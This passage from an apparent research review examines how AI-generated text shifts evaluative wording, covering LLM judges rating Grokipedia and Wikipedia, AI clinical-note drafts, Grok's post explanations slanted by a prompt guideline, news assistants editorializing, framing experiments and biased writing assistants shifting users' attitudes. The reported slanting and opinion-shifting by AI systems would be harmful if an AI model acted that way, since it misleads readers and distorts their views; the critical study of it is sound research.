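| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

All four judges found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, but their agreement on individual articles was low, with an alpha of 0.418 for Wikipedia and 0.375 for Grokipedia. All four gave the same rating to only 34% of Wikipedia's articles and 14% of Grokipedia's.

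These results are compatible because the judges differ in strictness. Suppose two judges each read ten articles from each encyclopedia. The strict judge rates seven Wikipedia articles and nine Grokipedia articles as biased. The lenient judge rates one Wikipedia article and two Grokipedia articles as biased, all of which the strict judge also flagged. They disagree on 13 of the 20 articles, and alpha is −0.27, worse than chance, but both rate more Grokipedia articles as biased. Alpha counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, whereas comparing the encyclopedias within each judge's ratings largely cancels it. Averaging over 1,394 pairs also removes much of the random error in single ratings.

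Low agreement is therefore a poor reason to reject the ranking, but it does make any single estimate of the share of biased articles unreliable. The biased share of Grokipedia would be 85% based on Claude's ratings and 16% based on DeepSeek's.

Unanimity doesn't prove the ranking right either, because the judges may share an error. A longer article gives a judge more chances to find a slanted passage, and the ratings don't adjust for length. The prompt also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86% of the labels stayed the same, so the definition probably didn't cause the ranking. But models trained partly on Wikipedia may treat its style as neutral even without the definition. The researchers didn't check the ratings against human ones.

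Grok's rating of its own encyclopedia is evidence against the simplest form of self-preference. Vlahos and colleagues go further and conclude that the patterns come from the articles rather than the judges' biases, but this doesn't follow if all four judges share a bias. Grok's ratings also showed the smallest gap of the four, which could reflect some leniency toward its own prose or just less sensitivity to differences in neutrality.

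The direction of the ratings is harder to explain by length or style. Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician to experts' scores of their party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality, and regressed the difference between the two articles' ratings on these scores. For an average politician, Grokipedia's article was rated 0.165 points more favourable. This advantage grew by 0.226 points for each standard deviation that the party stood further to the economic right, and shrank by 0.172 points for each standard deviation of greater support for LGBT equality.

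In separate regressions for each encyclopedia, the economic pattern came almost entirely from Grokipedia. On LGBT equality, Wikipedia's wording leaned toward supporters and Grokipedia's leaned against them. The nine dimensions and the identity of the judge together explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

Each judge read both articles about the same person, so a judge's liking for right-wing politicians would tend to shift both ratings in the same way, and taking the difference between them would cancel much of that preference. The ratings are fairly good evidence that the two encyclopedias differ in whom they favour. But each rating combined tone, balance, fringe views and disputed claims, so it can't show whether Grokipedia praises a minister in warmer words or just leaves out a scandal.

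### AI drafts of clinical notes

Many clinics now use software that transcribes consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared such drafts with the versions clinicians signed. The notes came from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, which tried two commercial products between 2023 and 2025. A program searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 terms that earlier research had listed as stigmatizing.

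At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. Clinicians' edits added listed terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all of them from 2,371 others. The individual terms make it doubtful that this increase means clinicians write more harshly than the software.

| Term | Mentions in AI drafts | Mentions in final notes |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
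| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 |
| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

"Control" alone accounts for 35% of the mentions in drafts. It can be used to blame a patient, as in "refuses to control her diet", but it is also everyday medical vocabulary, and "blood pressure under good control" is neutral or even favorable. "Failure" will often be part of "heart failure", and the list also counts "non-alcoholic", which is in the name of a common liver disease. Word lists usually have this weakness, and here it affects the most frequent entries. The 21.4% is best read as the share of drafts containing a word that is sometimes stigmatizing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting terms doesn't capture their context. Clinicians could read a few hundred of the matches to estimate how many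 disparage the patient.

The list distorts the comparison as well as the totals. Mentions of "control" fell during editing, which hides part of the increase in other terms. Total mentions rose by 16% with "control" included and by 29% without it.

About three-quarters of the net increase comes from two words, "states" and "apparently". "Apparently" can cast doubt on a patient's account, so its rise may matter. The significance of "states" is much less clear. Some researchers think it distances the clinician from what the patient said, but in one of the Wikipedia edits discussed earlier, an editor chose "stated" as the neutral replacement for "claimed". If the software tends to write "the patient states" where doctors write "the patient reports", the count will rise with no change in attitude.

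The study's most important limitation is that Zhou and colleagues had neither recordings nor transcripts of the conversations the software drafted from, so they could not tell whether it added or removed listed terms. A draft rate of 21.4% would mean that the software removed such language if 30% of the matching stretches of conversation contained a listed term, but that it added some if 10% did.

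A transcript would help, but researchers would also need a note that a clinician wrote about the same visit without seeing the AI draft, because notes differ from speech no matter who writes them. Few doctors would call a patient a "poor historian" to their face, for example, but the phrase appears in notes.

Even the study's measurement of how clinicians' edits change the drafts mixes two causes. Clinicians change words, but they also add facts from earlier visits and test results, so "uncontrolled" may enter a note because a laboratory result came back. Zhou and colleagues also had to leave out 32,034 pairs in which the final section was empty. Some of these pairs may contain drafts that clinicians rejected, possibly for their wording.

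### X's explanations of posts

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that makes Grok give background on another user's post. X has published the button's prompt, so researchers can change the company's instructions one at a time. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also ran the rewriting experiment on contested topics, used the prompt to audit how Grok explains posts about abortion.

The study used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still online, with at most one per account. It put each post's address into X's prompt and sent the prompt to Grok 4.1 Fast with web search turned on. As in the real feature, Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time. Five runs per post gave 1,170 claims, which GPT-5.4 labelled as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

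For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it, and most were neutral. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for similarity among claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38 points). The estimate is rough because the sample had only 78 posts.

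The comparisons so far are between two groups of posts rather than between a text and its source, and the groups may differ in more than their stance. For example, pro-life posts might more often make factual claims that Grok can find support for. In the second half of the audit, Tsirtsis and colleagues largely avoid this problem by running the same posts again with each of the four content guidelines in X's prompt removed in turn.

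- The first asks for relevant and surprising context. Including it made neutral claims more common.
- The second tells Grok to avoid stating the obvious. Including it didn't significantly increase the imbalance.
- The third reads "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". Including it produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones.
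- The fourth asks for scientific studies and data. Including it made neutral claims less common.

The third guideline added about 20 points to the difference in support. Without it, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The posts were the same with and without the guideline, so differences between pro-life and pro-choice posts can't explain the change.

The audit can't show which part of the guideline matters, because the researchers removed the whole sentence. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* attributes the imbalance to the words about challenging mainstream narratives, but the sentence also included "based", internet slang, especially common on the political right, for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions. Testing the two phrases separately would take little work. Trying the guideline on other topics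 would also be worthwhile, because "mainstream" may suggest a different side in a debate on nuclear power.

The researchers also reconstructed the feature using X's published prompt and xAI's public interface, so their results apply to the live feature only if X runs it the same way.

GPT-5.4 mostly labelled the choice of facts rather than the choice of words. Its instructions included sample claims. A statistic that giving birth is riskier than having an abortion counts as support for abortion, and a study reporting higher anxiety after abortion counts as opposition. Grok could state either claim in neutral language, so the audit is evidence of emphasis framing, and a search for loaded wording might have found nothing.

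### AI assistants' answers about the news

Public broadcasters have run the largest human assessments of deployed systems. In the first, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. According to Owen (2025), BBC journalists expert in each topic reviewed the answers for accuracy, impartiality and how they represented BBC content. Press Gazette quotes Deborah Turness, the BBC's head of news, as saying the assistants "tend to inject opinions into their answers".

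In a second round, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended the work to 22 organizations in 18 countries, as reported in the BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists rated 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The answers came from the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025, well over a year before the models of late 2026.

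One of the criteria, editorialization, is close to an evaluative shift. The report defines it as adding words that aren't in the cited source and imply a point of view or value judgment. Journalists judged whether answers that used their own organization's reporting introduced editorialization or attributed opinions to the organization. They could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

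The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports a headline figure of 45% of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind, which is a poor measure of wording. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, and an answer could have such an issue just by giving no source. Accuracy came next at 20%, then missing context at 14%. Editorialization ranked below these, so it was a significant problem in at most 14% of answers.

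Even that ceiling doesn't measure how often assistants change a text's judgments, because the journalists recorded many such changes under other headings. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The report lists this as an accuracy problem. Perplexity clearly softened the loaded wording of a quotation from the head of a British trade union, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". The report lists this under the accuracy of quotations.

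The definition also covers only words that an assistant adds. If an article says that ministers "ignored" a warning and the assistant writes that they "received" it, the answer is kinder to the ministers, but a journalist looking for added opinions might well miss the change. The criterion also doesn't record the direction of a change, so its rate can't show whether the wording shifts in one direction.

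The comparison text is the article that the assistant cites, which is a better baseline than a rival encyclopedia. But an assistant often draws on several sources for one answer, so a loaded word missing from the BBC article may come from a newspaper that the assistant also used. Attributing that word to the BBC is still a fault, but the model didn't introduce the word. The raters also saw no answers by human journalists to the same questions, and they knew they were assessing AI systems' use of their own employers' work. Mixing in unlabeled answers by journalists would show how often journalists find editorialization in each other's writing.

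The BBC and EBU compare the two rounds using only the BBC's data, which cover 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and editorialization also became less common. Better models are a likely reason, but the two rounds differed slightly in method and definitions. The BBC also tested paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

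## Experiments on how wording affects readers

Even a well-measured change in wording may have no effect on readers. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the effects of wording for decades, usually by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a human-written text. Some one-word changes shifted people's answers a lot and others barely did, and it is hard to tell from the words alone which changes will matter.

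### Single labels

Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, asked 96 people to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat", a standard case of equivalence framing. People rated the "75% lean" beef higher, but the gap was smaller when they had tasted it. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model. If the label alone would lead to a rating of 6 or 4, and the taste alone to a 5, averaging the two shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1. Someone who reads only a summary has no second source of information comparable to taste, so a loaded word in it may affect them more than the same word in a full article.

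The effect of wording can also depend on the reader. *Framing Effects with Differential Impact* (Braun, Gaeth and Levin, 1997) tested chocolate in realistic packaging labelled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". Only women responded to the label, and fat content was particularly salient to them.

The best-known label effect in opinion research is much larger. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, support for spending on "welfare" is 43.7 percentage points lower than support for spending on "assistance to the poor". Other wording changes there have far smaller effects. "Improving the nation's education system" gets 4 points more support than "education", and "improving the condition of blacks" gets 7 points more than "assistance to blacks".

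People asked about spending on "welfare" may be answering a different question from people asked about spending on "the poor", since "welfare" brings particular government programs to mind and "the poor" brings people to mind. Rasinski offers this explanation in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* as an alternative to the usual view that question wording changes people's attitudes. Other survey data fit this explanation, because views on welfare spending follow party lines more closely than views on spending for the poor. A model that replaced one phrase with the other would therefore change the subject as well as the tone.

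Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, tested a closer pair of terms on 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences. Each clinician read a short description of someone who was either "a substance abuser" or had "a substance use disorder". Those who read "abuser" agreed more that the person was to blame and deserved punishment. The groups didn't differ on a scale about being a victim who needs treatment, or on whether the person was a threat to others, so measuring only perceived threat would have missed the label's effect.

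Choosing a term considered less stigmatizing doesn't always reduce measured stigma. *Adapting the Opening Minds Stigma Scale for Healthcare Providers* compared four versions of a stigma questionnaire that used different terms for opioid problems. Average scores ranged only from 35.5 to 38.7. The highest average, indicating the most stigma, was for "opioid use disorder", which researchers and clinicians generally consider one of the less stigmatizing terms.

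Stronger contrasts in medical notes have had clearer effects. In one experiment, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) read one of two notes about the same hypothetical man with sickle cell disease, a painful blood disorder. One note said he "refuses" his oxygen mask, and the other said he "is not tolerating" it. On a scale from 7 to 35, attitudes toward him averaged 20.3 after the stigmatizing note and 25.1 after the neutral one. Residents who read the stigmatizing note also chose less intensive pain treatment, scoring 4.7 compared with 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7.

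Both notes gave the same medical facts, but they differed in about 20 other ways, not all of them in wording. For example, the stigmatizing note mentioned that the man had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of loaded words and unflattering details, and cannot separate the two.

### Naming the person responsible

Transitivity coding can show that a rewrite has removed an agent. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, tested whether readers blame an agent less when the wording leaves the agent out. They gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs. Smith accidentally starting a restaurant fire. One version used agentive wording, such as "She had ignited the napkin!", and the other non-agentive, such as "The napkin had ignited!"

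Students who read the agentive version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689). Both differences were slightly over half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 and 0.52), a medium effect by the usual convention.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs. Smith. Raising the panel's score from 1 to 7, on a scale that ran to 8, increased the average payment by $549. Agentive wording increased the payment by $153, more than a quarter of that amount.

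A third experiment used an event that nearly all the participants had heard of, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The agentive account said that he "tore part of the bodice", and the non-agentive one said that "part of the bodice tore". Among 589 people recruited online, those who read the agentive account assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame on average, compared with 30% among those who read the non-agentive one. The effect was about the same for people who also watched a video of the incident. Wording didn't affect how much they blamed Jackson, so it didn't just make people harsher in general.

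Later studies have mostly replicated the results of the napkin story. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019) found effects on both blame and payment among undergraduates. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the original study's first two experiments with a large American sample and confirmed the results. With Croatian students reading in Croatian, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on payment. The two samples differed in more than language, so grammar may not explain the difference in results.

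These results apply only partly to the shelter sentence. The non-agentive counterpart of "The council closed the shelter" is "The shelter closed", which leaves open whether anybody closed it. "The shelter was closed" is a passive and still implies that somebody did. Fausey and Boroditsky point out that their contrast differs from the active-passive one. They also changed six verbs in one paragraph, and "she toppled the candle" arguably gives more information about the cause than "the candle toppled".

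Outside experiments, wording and blame are also correlated because writers choose words that fit what they believe. Fausey and Boroditsky found that trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 more often ended in a guilty verdict when the record contained "broke it" (76%) than "it broke" (70%). They note, however, that witnesses may have used agentive language about people who were guilty. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023) asked people to describe an event they had been shown. Those who thought the damage was intentional used more agentive verbs. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found related patterns in over 22,000 online posts by people asking whether they had been in the wrong.

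Readers who treat agentive wording as a sign of the writer's opinion are therefore often right, unless a model chose the verb.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. The report described crime as either a beast or a virus, with the same statistics in both versions. Readers then proposed solutions, which the researchers sorted into enforcement (such as more police and prisons) and social reform (such as better schools). In two of the experiments, readers instead chose one of four areas to investigate. The table also includes a later experiment by the same researchers, in which readers chose between street patrols and school reform.

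| Experiment | Participants | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Readers gave a synonym for the word first, and the report had no "beast" or "virus" | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, readers chose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
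| The same, with the metaphor in the last sentence | 172 with usable answers | 31% | 36% |
| Choice of two policies (2015) | 521 | 61% | 53% |

A single metaphorical word seemed to affect readers as much as several phrases did, but only when it appeared in a sentence about crime near the start of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows. Few readers noticed the metaphor's influence. In the first experiment, only 3% named it as the part of the report that had affected them most, and most of the others chose the statistics. Asking readers which words swayed them is therefore a poor way to identify loaded wording.

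*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found similar effects when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed up with four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a control version, "Crime is a problem". Because the original report contained other metaphors that might support the first one, such as weakened "defense systems", they also tested a version without the other metaphors.

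None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the first two, people favored enforcement more after reading the report than before, whichever version they read, so reading about crime itself shifted their views. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, so they had only a 27 to 28% chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026 people. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), its averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

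Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, that the meaning of one answer had changed. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programs as enforcement. People had earlier rated that option 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a 2014 sample rated it 37. With the option counted as reform, "beast" increased the choice of enforcement by about 5 points, both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the option, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky did so after seeing Steen and colleagues' results.

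The statistical support is weaker than the reply suggests. Across the two experiments, 34.0% of participants chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus", a difference that chance could easily produce in 876 people (p is about 0.16). The reported p-value of 0.041 comes from a model that an algorithm selected from many candidates. That model let the effect differ by sex, so the p-value applies only to women. The estimated effect for men was almost zero.

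The result for the choice between two policies has a similar problem. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a test of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing 61.0% with 53.4% directly gives a p-value of about 0.08.

A small effect is still plausible. In the pooled data, the metaphor significantly changed which of the five policies people preferred, mostly because "virus" made neighbourhood watch more popular. A meta-analysis covering 34,783 people also found that metaphors in political texts, including single-word metaphors, are persuasive on average. But an effect of around 5 points is much smaller than the 17 points in the original 2011 results.

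The reply also raises a difficulty in choosing a neutral baseline. Replacing "beast" with "problem" removes the metaphor but also makes crime sound less vivid. There may be no literal word that otherwise matches "beast".

### The ban on "illegal immigrant"

*Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) studied a wording change that reached the public through ordinary news, whereas laboratory readers see a text once and answer questions immediately. In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose copy many American outlets print with few changes, abruptly banned the term "illegal immigrant". Articles using the term then fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to other outlets.

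Nobody assigned people to newspapers at random, so Djourelova compared how opinion changed in counties with more and less exposure to AP copy. She measured exposure by how heavily the newspapers circulating in each county had relied on the AP before the ban. For instance, if support for tighter border security fell by 3 points in heavily exposed counties and 2 points in the others, the estimated effect would be a 1-point drop. This comparison cancels out permanent differences between counties, but not differences in trends that have other causes.

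According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered support for more border security by 0.8 percentage points after the ban, about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support for other restrictive immigration policies also fell, but views on healthcare and gay marriage didn't change. The effect was concentrated among moderates in places with fewer immigrants.

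To check whether counties whose newspapers use a lot of agency copy were becoming more liberal on immigration anyway, Djourelova repeated the analysis with exposure to Reuters, a rival agency that changed its wording later and less abruptly. The effect disappeared, which makes that explanation less likely.

The 0.8-point figure is an average over everyone in a county, including people who never read the local paper. If a quarter of residents read its immigration coverage and nobody else was affected, the effect on those readers would be about 3 points. Those readers would also have seen the new wording many times, so the 3 points would reflect repeated exposure, not the effect of changing one word in one article.

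The ban, too, may have changed more than wording. AP writers mostly stopped referring directly to people's legal status rather than using another term for it, so the coverage also lost a fact. Its volume, partisan slant and sentiment otherwise stayed much the same. Djourelova excluded the banned phrase when she scored slant and sentiment, so these scores serve to rule out other changes in the coverage, but a researcher who used similar scores to monitor the AP's copy would have missed the change that moved opinion.

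### Attitudes, behaviour and competing frames

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. These results suggest that framing has a more limited effect than in the "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language" described in a review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024). The review says people are easily drawn to such stories because so much money and power is at stake.

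Participants in the experiments above chose fines and pain treatments for hypothetical cases, so their answers fall somewhere between attitudes and behaviour. Shifts in such answers are weaker evidence than shifts in real treatment decisions of how a loaded note would affect what a doctor does on a busy ward.

Amsalem and Zoizner also found only small effects when experiments included competing frames, as political debate usually does. Someone who asks an assistant for a single summary may read that the council "shuttered" the shelter without seeing the council's own account, so the larger effects from experiments without competing frames could be a better guide there. But most political framing experiments test emphasis frames, so their average effect is a poor estimate of the effect of changing a single word.

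### Weighting a coding scheme by its effect on readers

A count of loaded words gives every listed word equal weight, although the effects of the word pairs containing "welfare" and "education" differ by a factor of ten. The count also depends on who wrote the list. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a deliberately narrow list and found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites another study that found it in 43 to 59% of clinical notes, depending on the type of note. Neither figure measures how many patients received worse care.

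Researchers could instead weight each category in a coding scheme by its measured effect on readers. They would write many pairs of texts that differ in only one category, such as whether the agent appears, and have people read one text from each pair. The average difference in answers would be the category's weight. The predicted effect of a rewrite would then be

predicted effect = sum over categories of (weight × number of changes)

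Suppose the outcome is how much readers blame the council, in standard deviations. The weights here are invented for illustration.

| Change | Weight | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a loaded verb | +0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds an intensifier, such as "very" | +0.02 | 3 | 0 |
| Removes the agent | −0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| **Loaded words added** | | 4 | 0 |
| **Predicted effect on blame** | | +0.11 | −0.30 |

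By word count, only rewrite A has changed. By predicted effect, rewrite B has changed more, and in the council's favour.

The experiments on readers suggest that each outcome needs its own set of weights, since "substance abuser" affected views on punishment but not on threat. Weights may also differ between groups of readers and between the first and last sentence of a text. The experiments also suggest that each category needs many word pairs, because a weight based on "welfare" alone would be far too high for most labels. Annotators must also be able to apply the categories. For example, separate weights for judgement and appreciation are of little use if annotators can't reliably tell the two apart.

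Uncertainty about a weight makes the result uncertain too. If a model removes the agent in an extra 10% of texts, a weight of −0.30 predicts an average fall in blame of 0.03 standard deviations. If the weight could plausibly be between −0.10 and −0.50, the fall could be between 0.01 and 0.05, and coding more texts wouldn't narrow that range.

A low weight doesn't excuse every change, since a paraphrase should keep the author's attitude even if no reader's opinion of the council moves.

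### From strong contrasts to slight ones

Experimenters usually choose strong contrasts because they want to find out whether an effect exists. Models often make smaller changes, such as replacing "closed" with "shuttered". The two notes about the man with sickle cell disease differed by about 20 changes and produced a 4.8-point difference in attitudes. That averages 0.24 points per change, but there is no reason to expect every change to have had the same effect. Three or four phrases may have caused most of the difference, or readers may have started to dislike the patient only after several negative phrases. In either case, a rewrite with one such change might have no effect.

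Researchers could test this by giving different readers notes with 1, 5, 10 or 20 of the changes, chosen at random. An effect that rises steadily with the number of changes would support adding up weights, while one that appears only at 10 would count against it.

Detecting small effects requires many participants. With two separate groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations requires about 16/d² people per group. That is about 64 for the effect of half a standard deviation in the napkin story, 1,600 for an effect of 0.1 and 6,400 for an effect of 0.05. Having each person read many short texts would reduce these numbers, but readers might then guess what the experiment is about.

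Laboratory experiments may, however, understate the effect of repeated wording. A laboratory reader sees a slight change once, while the public saw the AP's new wording in article after article. If a widely used model always leans the same way, effects too small to detect after one reading could add up, or they could fade as readers get used to the wording. An experiment would have to follow the same readers for weeks to find out.

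## Readers of text that a model has altered

Few experiments have measured how readers respond to text that a model has altered. In most of them, the researchers either selected large changes or instructed the model to make them. The results show how altered text can affect readers, but provide much less evidence about the unrequested shifts in ordinary summaries and paraphrases.

### Buying a product after reading a summary

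In the purchasing experiment by Alessa and colleagues, 70 people read original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive summary and 52.3% after reading an original review.

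Alessa and colleagues write that readers of the summaries were "32% more likely" to purchase, but 32 is the difference in percentage points (84 minus 52, after rounding). In relative terms, the summaries made a purchase 60% more likely.

The percentages probably don't mean that 84% of people would have bought the product in a shop. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as an electric kettle. If so, 52% is about what we'd expect from people with no preference, and a slight advantage could be enough to make people choose one of two similar kettles. In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues also report that people would pay only 4.5% more for a product after reading the altered summary, a much smaller effect than the 31-point gap suggests.

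The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 690 choices, or about ten per person. The test treats these choices as independent, although one person's ten choices probably resemble each other. But even if each person's answers counted as a single choice, comparing 35 people with 35 others would give a p-value of about 0.005.

The selection of the summaries matters more. The experiment used only summaries that had turned positive, which about 4% of review summaries did, and UC San Diego describes the examples as extreme changes of framing. If that 4% raised purchases by 31 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect of a summary would be about 1.3 points.

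The true average could be negative. About 7.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries made a positive review neutral or negative. If each of those lowered purchases by 15 points, they would almost exactly cancel the gain from the 4% that turned positive. Even with no average effect, sellers whose praise disappeared would lose customers, and some buyers would choose the wrong product.

The experiment also can't separate tone from the other effects of summarizing. A summary is shorter and easier to read, and it may omit a complaint about the battery that would have put off any buyer. A third group could have read summaries that kept the review's original tone. If that group bought about as often as the people who read the full reviews, the difference in buying would probably be due to the change of tone or the missing complaints, not the summary format.

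An experiment with randomly chosen summaries would measure the average effect directly, but detecting a difference of 1.3 points would take about 25,000 choices in each group. A smaller experiment could test equal numbers of summaries that became more positive, became more negative or kept their tone, then weight each result by how common that kind of summary is. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the effect on readers grows with the amount of alteration. The smaller experiment could show that too if it included small changes.

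Researchers could also use models to pick out texts worth testing on people, but only if models react to wording much as people do. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) presents a dataset for checking this, with positive and negative framings of real sentences.

*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* examines the summaries that Amazon automatically generates from many customers' reviews and shows to shoppers. Sellers who manipulated their reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers with similar average ratings, and their sales rank improved more after Amazon introduced the feature. The study covers real purchases, and no experimenter chose the summaries for their framing. However, manipulators may also have bought more advertising or more fake reviews during the same period. The summaries may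 also have helped them by repeating false praise, which is a different fault from rewording honest reviews.

### News rewritten to be extreme or one-sided

Khatiwada and colleagues used several language models to rewrite real political news articles with either neutral or extreme sentiment and either balanced or one-sided framing. They checked the resulting four versions with software and human reviewers. They then recruited 180 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 45 to each version. Another 45 people read an original article. Participants rated the article's trustworthiness and bias, how much they agreed with it, and their emotional response.

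Khatiwada and colleagues describe their results differently in the abstract and the introduction. In the abstract, they report that extreme sentiment increased negative emotions and lowered trust, while framing had more nuanced effects. In the introduction, they write that sentiment "produced minimal changes" and that framing had more influence on perceived bias and imbalance. They call this influence "descriptive", which suggests that the differences may not have been statistically significant.

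According to the abstract, readers saw more bias in articles that were balanced but extreme in sentiment. The researchers attribute this to the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views perceive even balanced coverage as biased against them. A balanced article about the shelter might quote residents calling the council "heartless" and councillors calling the shelter "a disgrace". Supporters of either side could mainly remember the insult aimed at them.

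Either account is a reason not to rely on sentiment scores alone. If the introduction is right, a sentiment score misses the feature that matters more for perceived bias. If the abstract is right, the effect of extreme sentiment depends on whether the article is balanced, so two rewrites with the same score could draw different reactions. Readers' ratings of bias can also mislead, because a balanced article can seem biased. A researcher who used these ratings to decide which rewrites were fair might reject one that represented both sides.

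The groups were too small to detect slight effects. Comparing all 90 readers of extreme versions with all 90 readers of neutral ones gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. The study would have the same chance of detecting that sentiment mattered more in balanced articles than in one-sided ones if the two effects differed by about 0.83 standard deviations.

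The models also made unrequested changes, such as dropping quotations from some articles. Khatiwada and colleagues attribute the lost quotations to how the models tend to rewrite text rather than to the experimental design. If one version lost more quotations than another, readers might have trusted it less partly because it quoted fewer named people.

Telling readers that a language model had modified the article led them to rate it as modestly more trustworthy. But they learned this after giving their first ratings, and they were shown the original article at the same time. Their trust may have risen because they could check what the model had changed. If so, a "modified by AI" label alone might not have the same benefit.

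The most relevant comparison for unrequested shifts is between readers of an original article and readers of a neutral, balanced rewrite. With 45 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and an ordinary paraphrase would have to be quite careless to have an effect that large.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A Cornell study published in *Science Advances* in 2026 tested people who were writing, not reading. In experiments with 2,582 participants, the researchers set up an autocomplete assistant to favour one side of a societal issue, and the writers' attitudes moved toward that side. According to the abstract quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, warning participants about the bias before or after they used the assistant didn't reduce the shift.

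In the study, the assistant also had a stronger influence than similar suggestions shown as static text, so seeing the arguments can't fully explain the shift in attitudes. One possible explanation is that people who accept a suggestion come to regard the opinion as their own.

This is only indirect evidence about accidental shifts in summaries. Readers of a summary see something closer to the static text, which had less influence than the suggestions. The suggestions also consistently supported one side, while a summarizer's wording may be harsher in one text and kinder in the next. An autocomplete assistant can also supply a whole new argument, which is a bigger change than replacing "closed" with "shuttered".

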